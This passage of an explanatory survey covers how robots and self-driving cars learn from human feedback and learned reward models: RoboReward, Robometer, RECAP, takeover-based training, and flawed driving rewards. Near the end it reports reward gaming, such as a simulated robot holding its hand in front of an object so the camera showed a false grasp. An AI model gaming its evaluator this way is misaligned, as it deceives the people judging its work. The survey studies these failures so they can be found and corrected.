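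### Adding the instruction to the input

Both teams had to train a new reward model for each task. A classifier that recognises a book on a shelf cannot detect whether a mug is on a coaster. Recent models take a written instruction as input along with the video, so one model can evaluate both tasks. One video can also supply several training examples, because a robot putting a pepper in a pot succeeds at one instruction and fails at many others.

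The main difficulty is finding enough recordings of failed attempts. Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of about a million robot recordings, consists of demonstrations, nearly all of them successful. A reward model could fit them almost perfectly by giving every video the maximum score.

For RoboReward, Lee and colleagues took up to 1,200 demonstrations from each dataset in that collection and gave them the top grade of 5. They made failures from the same videos in two ways:

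- They kept the video and changed the instruction. For the pepper video, "clean the pot" would be a complete failure, while an instruction to put the pepper on a shelf would earn partial credit because the robot did move the pepper. Language models wrote these instructions, and a vision-language model rejected examples whose grade didn't fit.
- They kept the instruction and cut the video short, so that the robot appeared to stop partway through.

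Lee and colleagues added real failures from RoboArena, a project in which people score robots' attempts at a wide range of tasks. The training set contained 45,072 graded examples. They used it to fine-tune two sizes of Qwen3-VL, an open vision-language model, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. For each size, they kept the version with the smallest average error on separate validation tasks.

Without the artificial failures, the smaller model's average error on test videos rose from 0.85 grades to 1.45. Its error on the RoboArena videos hardly changed, so real failures from one type of robot were not enough to teach the model about other types.

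Lee and colleagues also tested in simulation whether a reward model should learn to predict grades or just success or failure. Policies learned much more slowly from predicted success or failure than from predicted grades. The simulator's own success signal worked well as a reward, so the problem was in learning to predict it.

They then trained a real robot arm to move a toy monkey onto a towel and to open a drawer. The training algorithm, DSRL, left the starting diffusion policy unchanged and learned which random noise to feed it. The table shows success rates over 20 trials for three sources of reward.

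| Reward | Toy monkey | Drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model for robotics | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 50% | 80% |
| A person's verdict | 75% | 90% |

RoboReward clearly improved on the starting policy. It is less certain that it does worse than a person, because the gap was only five successes with the monkey and two with the drawer. Trials of a finished policy also don't show how much the result would vary if training were repeated.

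### Learning from comparisons between videos

Failed recordings are hard to label frame by frame, because the robot may make progress, lose it and try again. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues trained Robometer to rank failed videos below successful ones, so they did not have to score each frame of the failed ones.

Robometer also starts from Qwen3-VL, in the 4-billion-parameter size. During training it reads an instruction and two videos, sampled at eight frames each so that it can't use length as a clue. It produces three kinds of output, each with its own loss, and training minimises the sum of the losses:

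- **Progress.** The model estimates progress at each frame of one video. In a successful demonstration, the correct answer for frame t of T is t/T, so halfway through the video counts as half done. The model spreads probability over ten levels of progress, and the loss penalises it for putting too little on the levels nearest the correct answer.
- **Success.** The model estimates the probability that the robot has finished at each frame. In demonstrations, the correct answer is yes for the last frame and no for the others.
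- **Preference.** The model estimates which video better follows the instruction. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct video.

Some comparisons pair a success with a failure at the same task. Others pair videos of different tasks, and the video that doesn't match the instruction gets a progress label of zero throughout. The rest pair a demonstration with a partly reversed copy, where the progress labels fall as the robot appears to undo its work.

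Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues tested what the comparisons added, using robots and scenes the model had not seen. They measured how well the model's final scores ordered failed, mediocre and successful attempts, where 1 is a perfect order and 0 is no better than chance. A model trained only on progress scored 0.31. Adding comparisons made from successful recordings raised this to 0.54, and adding real failures raised it to 0.64. All three versions were about equally good at giving higher scores to later frames of successful videos, so a test on successes alone would not have shown the improvement.

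When real robots were trained with DSRL, Robometer supplied the reward and determined when an attempt had succeeded. A policy that started at 20% success reached 85% with Robometer after at most 45 minutes of practice, compared with 55% with RoboReward. On a two-stage task, success rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer and stayed at 20% with RoboReward. RoboReward often gave the maximum score when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake.

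Over 20 trials, the difference on the simpler task (17 successes against 11) could be due to chance, but the difference on the two-stage task (14 against 4) is much less likely to be. The comparison used the smaller RoboReward model, whereas Lee and colleagues had trained their robot with the larger one. The model's size may not have mattered much, because the smaller model was slightly better at ordering attempts in Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues' own test.

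### RECAP: one verdict for each attempt

RoboReward and Robometer can evaluate a robot whose policy they weren't trained on, whereas RECAP trains its evaluator on the robot's own attempts. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how the robotics company Physical Intelligence used RECAP to improve a vision-language-action model that had already been trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations.

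A person marks each attempt as a success or a failure. The robot gets −1 for every step until the attempt ends, then 0 for a success or a large penalty for a failure. If it succeeds at step 100, its return from step 40 is −60, the negative of the number of steps remaining. The penalty has to be large because otherwise the −1 per step would give a quick failure a higher return than a slow success.

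A separate network, the value function, learns to predict these returns from the camera images and the instruction. It spreads its prediction over 201 possible values, and the average of that spread is its estimate V. RECAP then judges a stretch of N steps by its advantage:

A = (rewards over the next N steps) + V(after N steps) − V(now)

Calculating the advantage turns one verdict at the end of an attempt into a judgement of every action in it. Suppose V is −60 now and −45 ten steps later. The advantage is −10 − 45 + 60 = +5, because the robot made 15 steps' worth of progress in ten steps. If V is −55 ten steps later, the advantage is −5.

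The value function can also locate a mistake long before it causes a failure. Physical Intelligence's announcement of the method, *π*0.6* (2025), gives the example of a robot that struggles to fit a filter holder into an espresso machine because it picked the holder up at the wrong angle. A good value function drops at the bad grasp, so RECAP penalises the grasp as well as the failed insertion.

#### Training on good and bad actions

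RECAP compares each advantage with a threshold set for the task and adds a text label, positive or negative, to the policy's input. The policy then learns to predict the recorded actions, including bad ones, given their labels. When the robot is working, the label is always positive.

A made-up example shows why this improves on copying. Suppose that 20% of recorded grasps are straight and 80% are tilted, and that 90% of the straight ones and 10% of the tilted ones have a positive label. A policy that copies everything grasps straight 20% of the time. Among the positive examples, straight grasps make up

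(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 69%

so the policy grasps straight 69% of the time when it receives a positive label.

This requires only supervised learning, which suits large policies that generate movements from noise. Standard policy-gradient methods need the probability of each action, which is hard to compute for such policies. Amin and colleagues also trained policies on the same T-shirt-folding data with an approximate policy-gradient method and with a method that gives more weight to better actions. Both policies completed far fewer shirts per hour than the one trained with RECAP.

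RECAP uses advantages more safely than the algorithms discussed earlier that wrongly use them as rewards. It never sums its advantage labels over time, so the robot can't accumulate them by going in circles.

#### Corrections and results

On some attempts, an expert watches the robot and takes over when it makes a mistake. RECAP assumes that these corrections are always good, so it gives all of the expert's actions a positive label without using the value function. Amin and colleagues use corrections to fix large mistakes and to show the robot solutions it wouldn't find by itself. They don't expect corrections to improve finer points such as speed, because taking over is disruptive and even experts do it inconsistently.

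The team collected a batch of attempts, retrained the value function and the policy, and repeated the process if necessary. The main results were:

- **Espresso and varied laundry.** Practice more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with the same policy after task demonstrations alone.
- **T-shirts and shorts.** Two rounds of 300 attempts, with no corrections, raised successes per hour by about 50%.
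- **Cardboard boxes.** Each of two rounds had 600 attempts without corrections and 360 with them. Successes per hour fell after the first round but had doubled by the end of the second.
- **A T-shirt with its collar facing up.** The starting policy often failed from the position that the team chose for this test. After two rounds of 600 attempts without corrections, it succeeded 97% of the time.

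The two shirt experiments are the best evidence that the verdicts themselves improved the policy, because the robot received no corrections in them. The box result can't separate the effect of practice from that of corrections. Success rates reached 90% or more on every task except varied laundry. The robot also made espresso drinks for 13 hours straight. Attempts that ran over a time limit counted as failures, and these made up most of the remaining failures with boxes.

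### Five kinds of output

These models all produce numbers that people call rewards, but the numbers mean different things. In their November 2026 survey, Liang, Lin and colleagues sort reward models by what each model's output represents.

| Kind of output | Question it answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Is the task done, or will it fail? | RoboReward's grade for a whole attempt |
| Absolute progress | How far along is it? | *Rewarding DINO*'s score for a state |
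| Relative | Which is better? | *Robo-Dopamine*'s comparison of two moments |
| Temporal value | Which stage is it at, and how well is it going? | RECAP's predicted return |
| Hybrid | What happened, and on what evidence? | Robometer's progress, success and preference |

If a robot drops a cup that it can easily pick up again, its progress falls and the time it needs rises, but its chance of eventually succeeding may barely change. A temporal value can also depend on who is controlling the robot, whereas a measure of progress should not. RECAP's value function predicts how well the policies and people in its data would do from a given situation, so the correct prediction changes as the policy improves.

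### Three uses for a score

**Filtering data** means choosing which recordings a policy should learn from. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues used Robometer to pick the 100 segments most relevant to a task from unlabelled recordings of a two-armed robot doing many things. Policies fine-tuned on those segments succeeded 4.5 times as often, on average, as policies trained on the best alternative selection. The other selections also contained many segments of the right task, but more of those segments showed failures or clumsy attempts.

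**Choosing among candidate actions** happens while the robot is working. The policy proposes several actions, a model scores them, and the robot carries out the one with the highest score. The policy doesn't change. The model has to score each action before the robot takes it, so some systems first predict the images that would result. The model can only choose from the proposed actions, so any improvement also depends on the policy proposing good ones. Liang, Lin and colleagues warn that drawing more proposals can improve results by itself, so a fair test has to separate that effect from the quality of the scores.

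**Serving as the reward in reinforcement learning** changes the policy, and it is the hardest use for a reward model. Filtering and choosing only require the model to put the options in the right order. In reinforcement learning, adding a constant to every reward can change what the robot learns, even though the order stays the same. Training also keeps pushing the policy toward whatever scores well, including behaviour that the model scores highly by mistake. Liang, Lin and colleagues conclude that the best current models order whole attempts well enough for selecting and filtering, but that none is yet good enough to provide a reward at every step.

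That conclusion is consistent with the gains from RoboReward and Robometer. A reward with errors can still improve a policy that starts at 5% or 20% success, particularly if training is short.

### How much labelling remains

The newer reward models need no labels for a new task, but people have already done a lot of work to make this possible.

| System | Human work shared across tasks | Human work for each new task |
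|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | None | 80 photographs and 25 to 75 answers |
| Cabi and colleagues | Operating the robot to build up the store | Demonstrations, progress curves and two or three rounds of extra curves |
| RoboReward | Demonstrations, scores for RoboArena attempts and checks of the test videos | A written instruction |
| Robometer | Demonstrations, records of which attempts failed, and checks of when tasks ended in sample videos | A written instruction, and resetting the scene |
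| RECAP | Tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations | Demonstrations, a verdict on every attempt, resetting the scene and, for some tasks, corrections |

RECAP required 600 verdicts for T-shirts and shorts, 1,200 for the collar test and 1,920 for boxes. These are far fewer than the steering agent's 30,000 frame labels, but each verdict requires the robot to complete an attempt, and some attempts take several minutes.

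An automatic judge may save little work on a single task. Lee and colleagues' robot practised for 6,000 steps, with at most 70 steps per attempt, so the person judging it gave at least 86 verdicts. If someone already has to reset the scene after every attempt, pressing a button for success or failure takes little extra effort. Automatic judges are more useful when many robots practise many tasks, or when the team wants to score recordings that nobody has time to watch.

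*No Free Checker* describes a general trade-off between how easy a judgement is to get and how much it reveals about the task. Human verdicts take a lot of effort to collect but are closest to what people want, so researchers use them to train automated judges. An automated judge becomes less reliable as the robot's behaviour moves away from the examples that people labelled, and a team that stops collecting human verdicts loses its best way of noticing this.

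## How does human feedback train vehicles?

Unlike a robot arm, which can pick up a dropped T-shirt and try again, a car can kill someone if it makes a mistake on a road. It therefore can't learn there by crashing thousands of times, as the game-based steering agent did.

Serious failures are rare in ordinary driving, so recordings of good drivers contain few near-collisions or recoveries from them. Training a model to copy those recordings can also penalise a dangerous error and a harmless one equally. *DriveDPO* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with emergency braking. Suppose a human driver stops five metres behind a stationary lorry. A plan that stops six metres earlier leaves a gap of 11 metres, and one that stops six metres later hits the lorry, but both have a squared error of 36.

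Good driving depends on many factors. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists progress, travel time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and effects on everyone outside the car. These can conflict, and a label of "bad" doesn't show which the instructor had in mind. Late braking, for example, can frighten a passenger even if the car was never in danger. An instructor in the passenger seat also may not notice how the car's behaviour affects pedestrians and cyclists.

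### A reward that prefers a crash

Engineers often write a driving reward as a weighted sum of such qualities. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten of them in detail. One of the ten introduced CARLA, a driving simulator that researchers still use. Its reward for each step is

r = Δd + 0.05Δv − 0.00002Δc − 2Δs − 2Δo

Here Δd is progress along the route in metres, Δv is the change in speed in km/h, and Δc is the change in collision damage on a scale from 0 to 1. The last two terms are changes in how much of the car overlaps the pavement (Δs) and the opposite lane (Δo).

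A car that drives perfectly for half of a one-kilometre route and then crashes gets 500 for distance. The speed term adds up to zero because the car starts and ends at rest, and the crash subtracts at most 0.00002. The undiscounted return is therefore almost exactly 500, while a car that stays parked gets 0. The weight on collision damage would have to be 25 million times larger for the crash to stop scoring higher than staying parked.

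A completed trip earns 1,000, so an agent that can drive well still has a reason to avoid crashing. But an agent that is certain to crash still scores higher by setting off than by staying parked. Knox and colleagues could make the same comparison for nine of the ten publications, and in seven of them crashing scored higher than staying parked. They then calculated how often a car could crash under each reward function before staying parked would score higher. Even under the strictest one, that crash rate was about 2,000 times their rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. One of the nine reward functions was for a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

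A low collision penalty is practical early in training, when nearly every drive ends in a crash and a heavy penalty can teach the car never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives well, or gradually raising the penalty to its proper level. All eight research teams that described their process to Knox's group had instead adjusted the reward by trial and error until the agent drove acceptably.

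In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) found that designing a reward by trial and error can overfit it to one learning algorithm and its settings. They also watched experts design rewards, and the experts typically judged how good each action was in each state, although the algorithm maximises the sum of the rewards. People who trained virtual dogs made the same mistake when they praised steps that formed a loop.

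Learning the reward from human judgements avoids choosing the weights by hand, but the learned reward can have the same flaws as one with hand-chosen weights. Knox and colleagues note that there is no obvious way to evaluate a learned driving reward when the correct one is unknown. Their comparison of a crash with a parked car is at least a partial test for learned rewards too.

### A human explorer and a backseat driver

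An agent needs to see mistakes to learn from them, but it doesn't have to make them itself. In *ReNeg and Backseat Driver* (Beck, Littman and Papakipos, 2019), the data came from a person who drove in a simulator for an hour, sometimes making mistakes on purpose. The person drove as well as possible for 20 minutes, swerved from side to side for another 20, and spent the last 20 repeatedly drifting to one side of the road, straightening out and returning to the middle. A person can do this without leaving the road, but an exploring agent can't be relied on to stay on it.

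A second role, the backseat driver, was to rate the actions. The rater held a steering wheel and turned it left if the car should have been steering further left, by an amount that reflected the size of the error. Beck and colleagues had considered a slider from −1 to 1, but found the wheel more intuitive. They scaled each correction c to lie between −1 and 1 and converted it to feedback f:

f = 1 − |c| if the correction was in the direction the car was already steering, or very small

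f = −|c| otherwise

All the good driving got a feedback of 1. If the car was steering left and the rater turned the wheel further left by 0.3, the feedback was 0.7. If the rater turned it right by 0.3, the feedback was −0.3. This rule rewards a quick return to the middle of the road more than a slow one, but it penalizes oversteering heavily. A car that turns left a little too sharply may get −0.2 for needing a correction of 0.2 to the right, while a car that turns left much too gently may need a correction of 0.8 and get +0.2.

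A network then learned to steer from the camera image, with the loss

f(θ − θ̂)²

where θ is the recorded steering angle and θ̂ is the network's output. If θ is 0.2 and the network outputs 0.5, positive feedback pulls the output towards 0.2 and negative feedback pushes it away. Pushing is risky because there are two ways to move away from a bad action. If the right angle was −0.4, moving from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the loss but makes the steering worse. An agent that explored would eventually try other angles and find this out, but here the data are fixed.

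Beck and colleagues trained the network three times and let each version drive eight times. Before crashing or leaving the road, it drove on average more than 1.5 times as long as a network that copied only the actions with positive feedback. Training on the bad driving therefore helped, although the drives were short. In earlier tuning runs, one of the better versions lasted about 30 seconds.

The researchers also tried reward induction, in which a second network learned to predict the feedback from the image and a steering angle, and the car chose the angle with the highest prediction. This did worse than the weighted loss. The predictions seemed to depend mainly on the car's position and hardly on the angle, because almost everything the person did in a bad position had received bad feedback, apart from the brief moment of recovery. Such predictions can be used to detect a bad position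 but not to choose the steering angle that would correct it. The comparison was only preliminary, and the researchers focused their further tuning on the weighted loss.

### Distance before takeover

An experimental self-driving car on a road usually has a safety driver at the wheel, ready to take over. Each takeover provides feedback without separate labelling. In 2018 the British company Wayve used takeovers to train a real car. *Learning to Drive in a Day* (Kendall, Hawke and colleagues, 2018) describes the experiment as the first use of deep reinforcement learning on a full-sized autonomous vehicle.

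The car was a two-seat electric Renault Twizy with one forward-facing camera, and its task was to follow the lane on a 250-metre stretch of private road. The reward at each step was the car's forward speed, and an episode ended when the safety driver intervened or the speed exceeded 10 km/h. Adding up speed over time gives distance, so the car learned to travel as far as possible before the driver took over.

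The takeover has no penalty of its own. It matters because it stops the car from earning more. With the discount factor of 0.9 that Kendall and colleagues used, a car that holds a constant speed v until a takeover k steps away has a return of

v(1 − 0.9ᵏ) / (1 − 0.9) = 10v(1 − 0.9ᵏ)

This is 4.1v if the takeover is five steps away, 8.8v if it is 20 steps away and 10v if it never comes. The car therefore has a strong incentive to avoid an imminent takeover but almost none to avoid one 50 steps away.

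| Policy | Training episodes | Training time | Metres per takeover | Takeovers in test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random steering | – | – | 7.35 | 34 |
| Straight ahead at constant speed | – | – | 22.7 | 11 |
| Learned from raw images | 35 | 37 minutes | 143.2 | 1 |
| Learned from compressed images | 11 | 15 minutes | – | 0 |

The compressed version used an autoencoder, a network that learns to reduce an image to a short list of numbers from which it can rebuild the picture. This version drove the whole road after 195.5 metres of training, less than the length of the road. These are the best results for each method, and the researchers had first tuned the algorithm in a simulator. If the safety driver interrupted the car because another driver wanted to use the road, they could undo the episode and restore the policy to its earlier state, so the car didn't learn that it had done something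 wrong.

Kendall and colleagues identify two problems with extending this reward to ordinary driving. A car rewarded for travelling far without a takeover may avoid difficult manoeuvres, such as a right turn across traffic in Britain. The car also has fewer takeovers to learn from as it improves.

### The takeover as a penalty

A safety driver who takes over also shows the car what to do next, and interactive imitation learning trains the car to copy those corrections. But the corrections may be poor examples. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes a driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. Copying that driver teaches the car to brake hard at the last moment instead of avoiding the situation.

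RLIF uses the human's decision to intervene as the reward. The step just before a takeover gets −1 and every other step gets 0. If a takeover is k steps away, the return is −γᵏ, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, the return is −1 for an action that triggers a takeover immediately and −0.35 for one that leads to a takeover ten steps later. Q-learning can therefore penalize the earlier actions that made emergency braking necessary. RLIF doesn't fit a reward model, because the reward comes directly from the record of takeovers.

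The driver's corrections don't have to be good, but the driver must tend to take over when the vehicle is driving badly. Luo and colleagues tested this in simulation with an artificial supervisor that had one policy for acting and a separate value function for judging. The supervisor usually took over when its own action scored higher than the agent's on the value function by more than a set margin. On simulated tasks such as walking and moving objects with a robotic hand, RLIF did two to three times as well on average as the best version of DAgger, and its advantage was bigger when the supervisor was worse at the task. RLIF also worked on a real robot arm with a human supervisor, but Luo and colleagues did not test it on vehicles.

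With this reward, a parked car gets the highest possible return, 0, as long as nobody takes over. To get the car moving, the safety driver would have to take over or the designer would have to add a reward for progress. Wayve's reward avoids this problem because the car receives a reward only when it moves.

### What a takeover leaves out

A takeover shows that a person wanted the car to behave differently at that moment, in a situation the car's own driving had produced. It doesn't show which earlier action was the mistake or how serious the consequences would have been. Because the driver intervened, no one can find out whether the car would have recovered by itself.

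Some safety drivers are more cautious than others. Suppose one takes over when the car is two seconds from hitting a barrier, and another waits until it is half a second away. A car that is one second away gets a penalty of 1 from the first driver and none from the second. If each supervises half the driving, the average penalty is 0.5. If the cautious driver works only on motorways and the other only in towns, the car may learn to leave a wide margin on motorways and a narrow one in towns, where pedestrians are more common.

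The same problem affects takeovers as a measure of safety. When Knox and colleagues wrote, California required companies testing autonomous cars to report miles driven per takeover. A company whose drivers intervene early will look worse on this measure than one whose drivers hesitate, even though it may have fewer collisions. The figure also doesn't account for how difficult the roads were or what the takeovers prevented.

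The absence of a takeover is even harder to interpret. The driver may approve of what the car is doing, be distracted, or have decided that a clumsy lane change isn't worth correcting. A safety driver's main job is to prevent accidents, so they may not take over for discomfort, minor traffic offences or inconvenience to others. When they don't, RLIF gives these the same reward of 0 as excellent driving. A car that learns to avoid every takeover has therefore learned to drive in a way its supervisors will tolerate, which is a lower standard than driving they would call good.

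### Seven minutes of supervision

PVP4Real uses takeovers without turning them into a reward at all. Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, trained a wheeled delivery robot and a four-legged robot from scratch, with a person holding a joystick. When the person takes over, the method has two actions for the same situation: the one the robot wanted and the one the person chose. It trains a Q-network with the loss

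(Q(s, human action) − 1)² + (Q(s, robot's action) + 1)²

so the person's action gets a value near 1 and the overridden action a value near −1. Ordinary Q-learning, with a reward of zero everywhere, then spreads these values to earlier steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, an action that leads to a situation worth 1 has a target of 0.9, and the action before it 0.81. The policy learns to choose actions with high values and also to copy the person's corrections.

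RLIF assumes only that the person intervenes at the right time, while PVP4Real also assumes that the person's correction is good. PVP4Real's Q-values reflect human judgements, but it has no separate reward model that could train another robot.

The delivery robot learned to travel along a corridor using colour and depth images. Training took 2,000 steps, or about seven minutes of supervision, and finished within 15 minutes including computing time. The table compares its success rates over 20 trials with those of behavioural cloning from a similar amount of human demonstration.

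| Task | Behavioural cloning | PVP4Real |
|---|---|---|
| Driving down an empty corridor | 25% | 100% |
| Avoiding fixed obstacles | 50% | 85% |
| Avoiding a walking person | 45% | 90% |
| Emergency stop | 60% | 100% |

The four-legged robot learned to follow a person. When the person turned sharply, the robot kept up in all 20 trials, although nobody had demonstrated sharp turns in training. The cloned policy failed every time.

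These results show that a short period of live supervision can be more useful than the same amount of demonstration. They don't show how much the Q-values contributed, because the tests on real robots compared the method only with cloning. Part of the gain probably came from collecting corrections in situations that the robot's own actions had led to, which DAgger also does. Peng and colleagues compared PVP4Real with other takeover methods in a driving simulator and found that it needed fewer interventions than its predecessor, but the supervisor was a trained program. A slow robot in a corridor is also much easier to supervise than a car in traffic, where a person has less time to react.

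### A program in the driver's seat

TakeVLA applies takeovers to a much larger driving model, though the takeovers come from software. In *Learning from Mistakes*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) started with SimLingo, a vision-language-action model already trained on about 3.1 million frames of driving in the CARLA simulator. SimLingo describes its intended action in words before it plans a path. A rule-based program with full access to the simulator's internal state then supervised the model. The program took over for 2.5 seconds if the model failed to slow down behind another car, if a collision was less than a second away, or if the car was stuck in traffic.

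Each of three rounds produced about 40,000 frames of the program's driving and another 10,000 from the second before each takeover. The pre-takeover frames have no correct steering or braking to copy because the program hadn't yet taken over, so Gao and colleagues gave them a verbal label that fitted the coming problem, such as an instruction to stop now to avoid a collision. The model learned to produce the warning earlier, and because its driving depends on its words, it also acted earlier.

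The model then practised in two-second reconstructions of the takeover scenes. TakeVLA used an explicit reward that was hand-written rather than learned. The reward was minus the distance from the program's path, with a further 30 subtracted for each step in which the car overlapped another road user.

Three rounds raised the driving score on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 test routes in CARLA, from 84.8 to 89.7. The score combines route completion with penalties for infractions. The share of routes completed on time and without violations rose from 65% to 74%. The average time to collision, a measure of safety margin, rose by 12%.

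In tests after the first round, adding the program's takeover driving raised the success rate from 64.8% to 68.5%, and the later steps hardly changed it. The warnings mainly widened the safety margin, raising the average time to collision from 7.5 to 8.0 seconds.

A 2026 survey, *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* by Yang, Wang and colleagues, describes these as human takeovers, but no person was involved. Unlike a human driver, the program applies the same criteria every time, doesn't get tired and has access to the exact position of every vehicle. The experiment shows that a driving model can learn a lot from well-timed corrections, but not that human safety drivers would provide corrections that good.

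### Judges that learned from people

Some models that judge driving learned from human opinions and others from formulas, and papers often call both "reward models".

Waymo's dataset for end-to-end driving includes a rater feedback score, which measures how well a planned path agrees with people's ratings. Yang and colleagues collected published results that show why this is useful. Over five seconds, NoRD stayed slightly closer to the recorded driving than Fast-dDrive, with an average error of 2.89 metres against 2.91, but Fast-dDrive got the higher rater score, 7.82 against 7.71. The differences are small, but ranking models by closeness to one human's path evidently doesn't always give the same order as ranking them by human approval. Researchers use the score to test models on recorded scenes, where the other cars don't respond to the plan, so it can't show how a car would recover from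 its own mistakes.

DriveCritic is a vision-language model that learned from people's choices between pairs of driving plans. It is the closest of these systems to reward induction, and it can also pick the best of several plans while the car is driving. Yang and colleagues mention other work that derives rewards from passengers' physiological responses or brain activity. This avoids asking passengers for ratings but makes it harder to know what they are reacting to.

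### Judges that learned from rules

*DriveReward* (Chen, Li and colleagues, June 2026) also trained a model to judge driving, but used labels from formulas and a larger model instead of human judgements. The trained model has one billion parameters and scores a planned path from a front-view image. Most of its training labels came from formulas that check for collisions, leaving the road, progress, time to collision, comfort and whether the car followed its route. A larger vision-language model supplied the label for legality: 0 for running a red light, 0.5 for crossing a solid line and 1 for neither. The trained model matched the legality labels 98% of the time, which measures its agreement with the larger model, not whether the paths were legal.

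Its main target is the PDM score, a rule-based measure that many driving researchers use:

PDM = NC × DAC × (5EP + 5TTC + 2C) / 12

NC measures whether the car avoids at-fault collisions, DAC whether it stays on the drivable area, EP its progress, TTC its time to collision, and C its comfort. Each lies between 0 and 1. Because the formula multiplies by NC, a crash with an NC of 0 makes the whole score 0, however much progress the car made. A stationary car with full marks for everything except progress scores 7/12, or 0.58, so this formula passes the test that the CARLA reward failed. However, it scores only a few seconds of driving at a time, and comfort counts for at most a sixth of the total.

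Chen and colleagues trained the same driving model with several rewards and tested the results on Bench2Drive. Higher numbers are better in every column.

| Training | Driving score | Success rate | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 40.2 | 14.5% | 42.9 |
| Reward from DriveReward's predicted PDM score | 51.4 | 20.8% | 19.2 |
| Reward from the actual PDM score | 55.0 | 25.0% | 14.8 |
| Actual PDM score plus DriveReward's scores for route and legality | 57.1 | 27.2% | 11.4 |

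The learned judge gave about three-quarters of the improvement in driving score that the actual formula gave, even though it had learned from recordings of real roads and the test took place in a simulator. But comfort fell by more than half. It fell further with the formula itself, so errors in the learned judge can't be the main reason. A more likely reason is that the formula hardly distinguishes comfortable from uncomfortable driving. Chen and colleagues report that nearly every path in their data gets a comfort score of 1, so they left comfort out of their own test of the judge. A passenger who rated the rides would probably have noticed the drop in comfort.

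DriveReward was much less useful for choosing between plans. With four plans to choose from, a perfect judge would have raised another model's PDM score from 90.3 to 93.0, but DriveReward raised it only to 90.5.

The word "preference" can be misleading too. DriveDPO trains a policy on pairs of preferred and rejected paths, but no person compared them. Shang and colleagues chose the preferred path by combining its PDM score with its similarity to a human driver's path. The rejected path looked similar but had a low safety score. These pairs teach the policy that a small deviation can be dangerous, which plain imitation doesn't. However, any quality that the PDM score leaves out can affect the training only through the similarity to human driving.

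### Use on public roads

Wayve's car learned on a private road and PVP4Real's robots learned in a corridor and a car park, while the TakeVLA and DriveReward policies learned in simulation. Yang and colleagues report that tests on real vehicles are scarce because they require a vehicle, a safety driver and a permit. They list a few driving models tested on real roads or in real vehicles, but the vehicles, sensors, routes and measures differ too much to compare the results. They don't connect any of those tests to a reward learned from human judgements.

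Companies that test cars on public roads have records of takeovers, but you can't tell from these records how a company uses them. It may train its cars to copy the corrections, penalise the takeovers in training, or only use the records to find faults. Yang and colleagues say that published research still mostly uses takeovers and near-misses as a fixed dataset for a single stage of training. They call for a continuing loop in which each new policy faces the kinds of situation where the last one failed.

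## What do learned rewards credit that people would reject?

A research team can find many of a reward model's errors before training a robot on it. People and the model rate the same recordings of robots, and the team looks for behaviour that people rejected but the model scored highly. The recorded robots had not been trained on the model's score, so this comparison finds errors the model makes on ordinary behaviour.

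### Four causes

Such an error can come from the label, the instructor, the model or the camera, and each needs a different repair.

The label may leave out something that matters. The steering agent's instructor marked only whether the car was in the right lane, so a car that zigzags within that lane gets +1 on every frame, just like a car that holds steady. A reward model that matches these labels perfectly will reward the zigzag. More labels of the same kind won't change that, so the instructor has to answer a different question.

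The instructor may also make a mistake, such as approving a lane change from the passenger seat without noticing a motorcyclist in the next lane. If a rear camera recorded the motorcyclist, a second person could review the footage and correct the label. Researchers seldom measure how often instructors make such mistakes. *No Free Checker* observes that papers report a model's agreement with human judges far more often than the judges' own error rate. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) assembled 2,197 robot attempts from 14 public collections, inspected about a quarter of them by hand and replaced any whose label was wrong or ambiguous. The rest may still contain such labels.

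Even with correct labels, the model may generalise wrongly. Suppose every training video for "open the middle drawer" shows the middle drawer opening. A model that rewards any opening drawer fits those labels as well as one that checks which drawer it is. If the training set also included videos of the wrong drawer opening, labelled as failures, only the second model would fit the labels.

Finally, the camera may not show what a person needs to see to judge the behaviour correctly. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot in Christiano and colleagues' project that was supposed to grasp an object. It learned instead to hold its hand in front of the object, which looked like a grasp from the camera's position.

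If a reward model receives only a picture in which real and fake grasps look the same, better-informed instructors can't teach it to tell them apart. Suppose that 30% of the clips that look like a grasp from this angle show a real one, and that approval counts as 1 and rejection as −1. Instructors who judge by appearance approve of all the clips, and the learned reward is 1. Instructors who know the truth approve of 30%, and a model trained with squared error gives both real and fake grasps a reward of 2 × 0.3 − 1 = −0.4. The picture itself has to change, as it did when OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge depth.

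A model can also mistake a failed attempt for a success when the cameras have recorded the failure. In one of Navasardyan and colleagues' examples, grapes seem to be in a gripper's jaws from one camera, but two other cameras show them still on the table. Gemma-4-31B-it, an open general-purpose model, received all three views and judged the attempt a success.

### Three reward models against human rankings

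*Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) compared three reward models with human judgements from RoboArena, where several policies attempt the same task from similar starting positions and a person scores each attempt from 0 to 100. It covered 723 tasks, with two to six attempts at each. The models were GVL, which here used GPT-5 to estimate completion from shuffled frames; ReWiND, which learns from demonstrations and altered copies of them; and Robo-Dopamine, a vision-language model fine-tuned to estimate progress.

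Tian and colleagues added up a model's rewards over all the steps of each attempt. Whenever a person had scored one attempt above another, the researchers checked whether the model's totals put the two in the same order. Guessing would get half of these pairs right.

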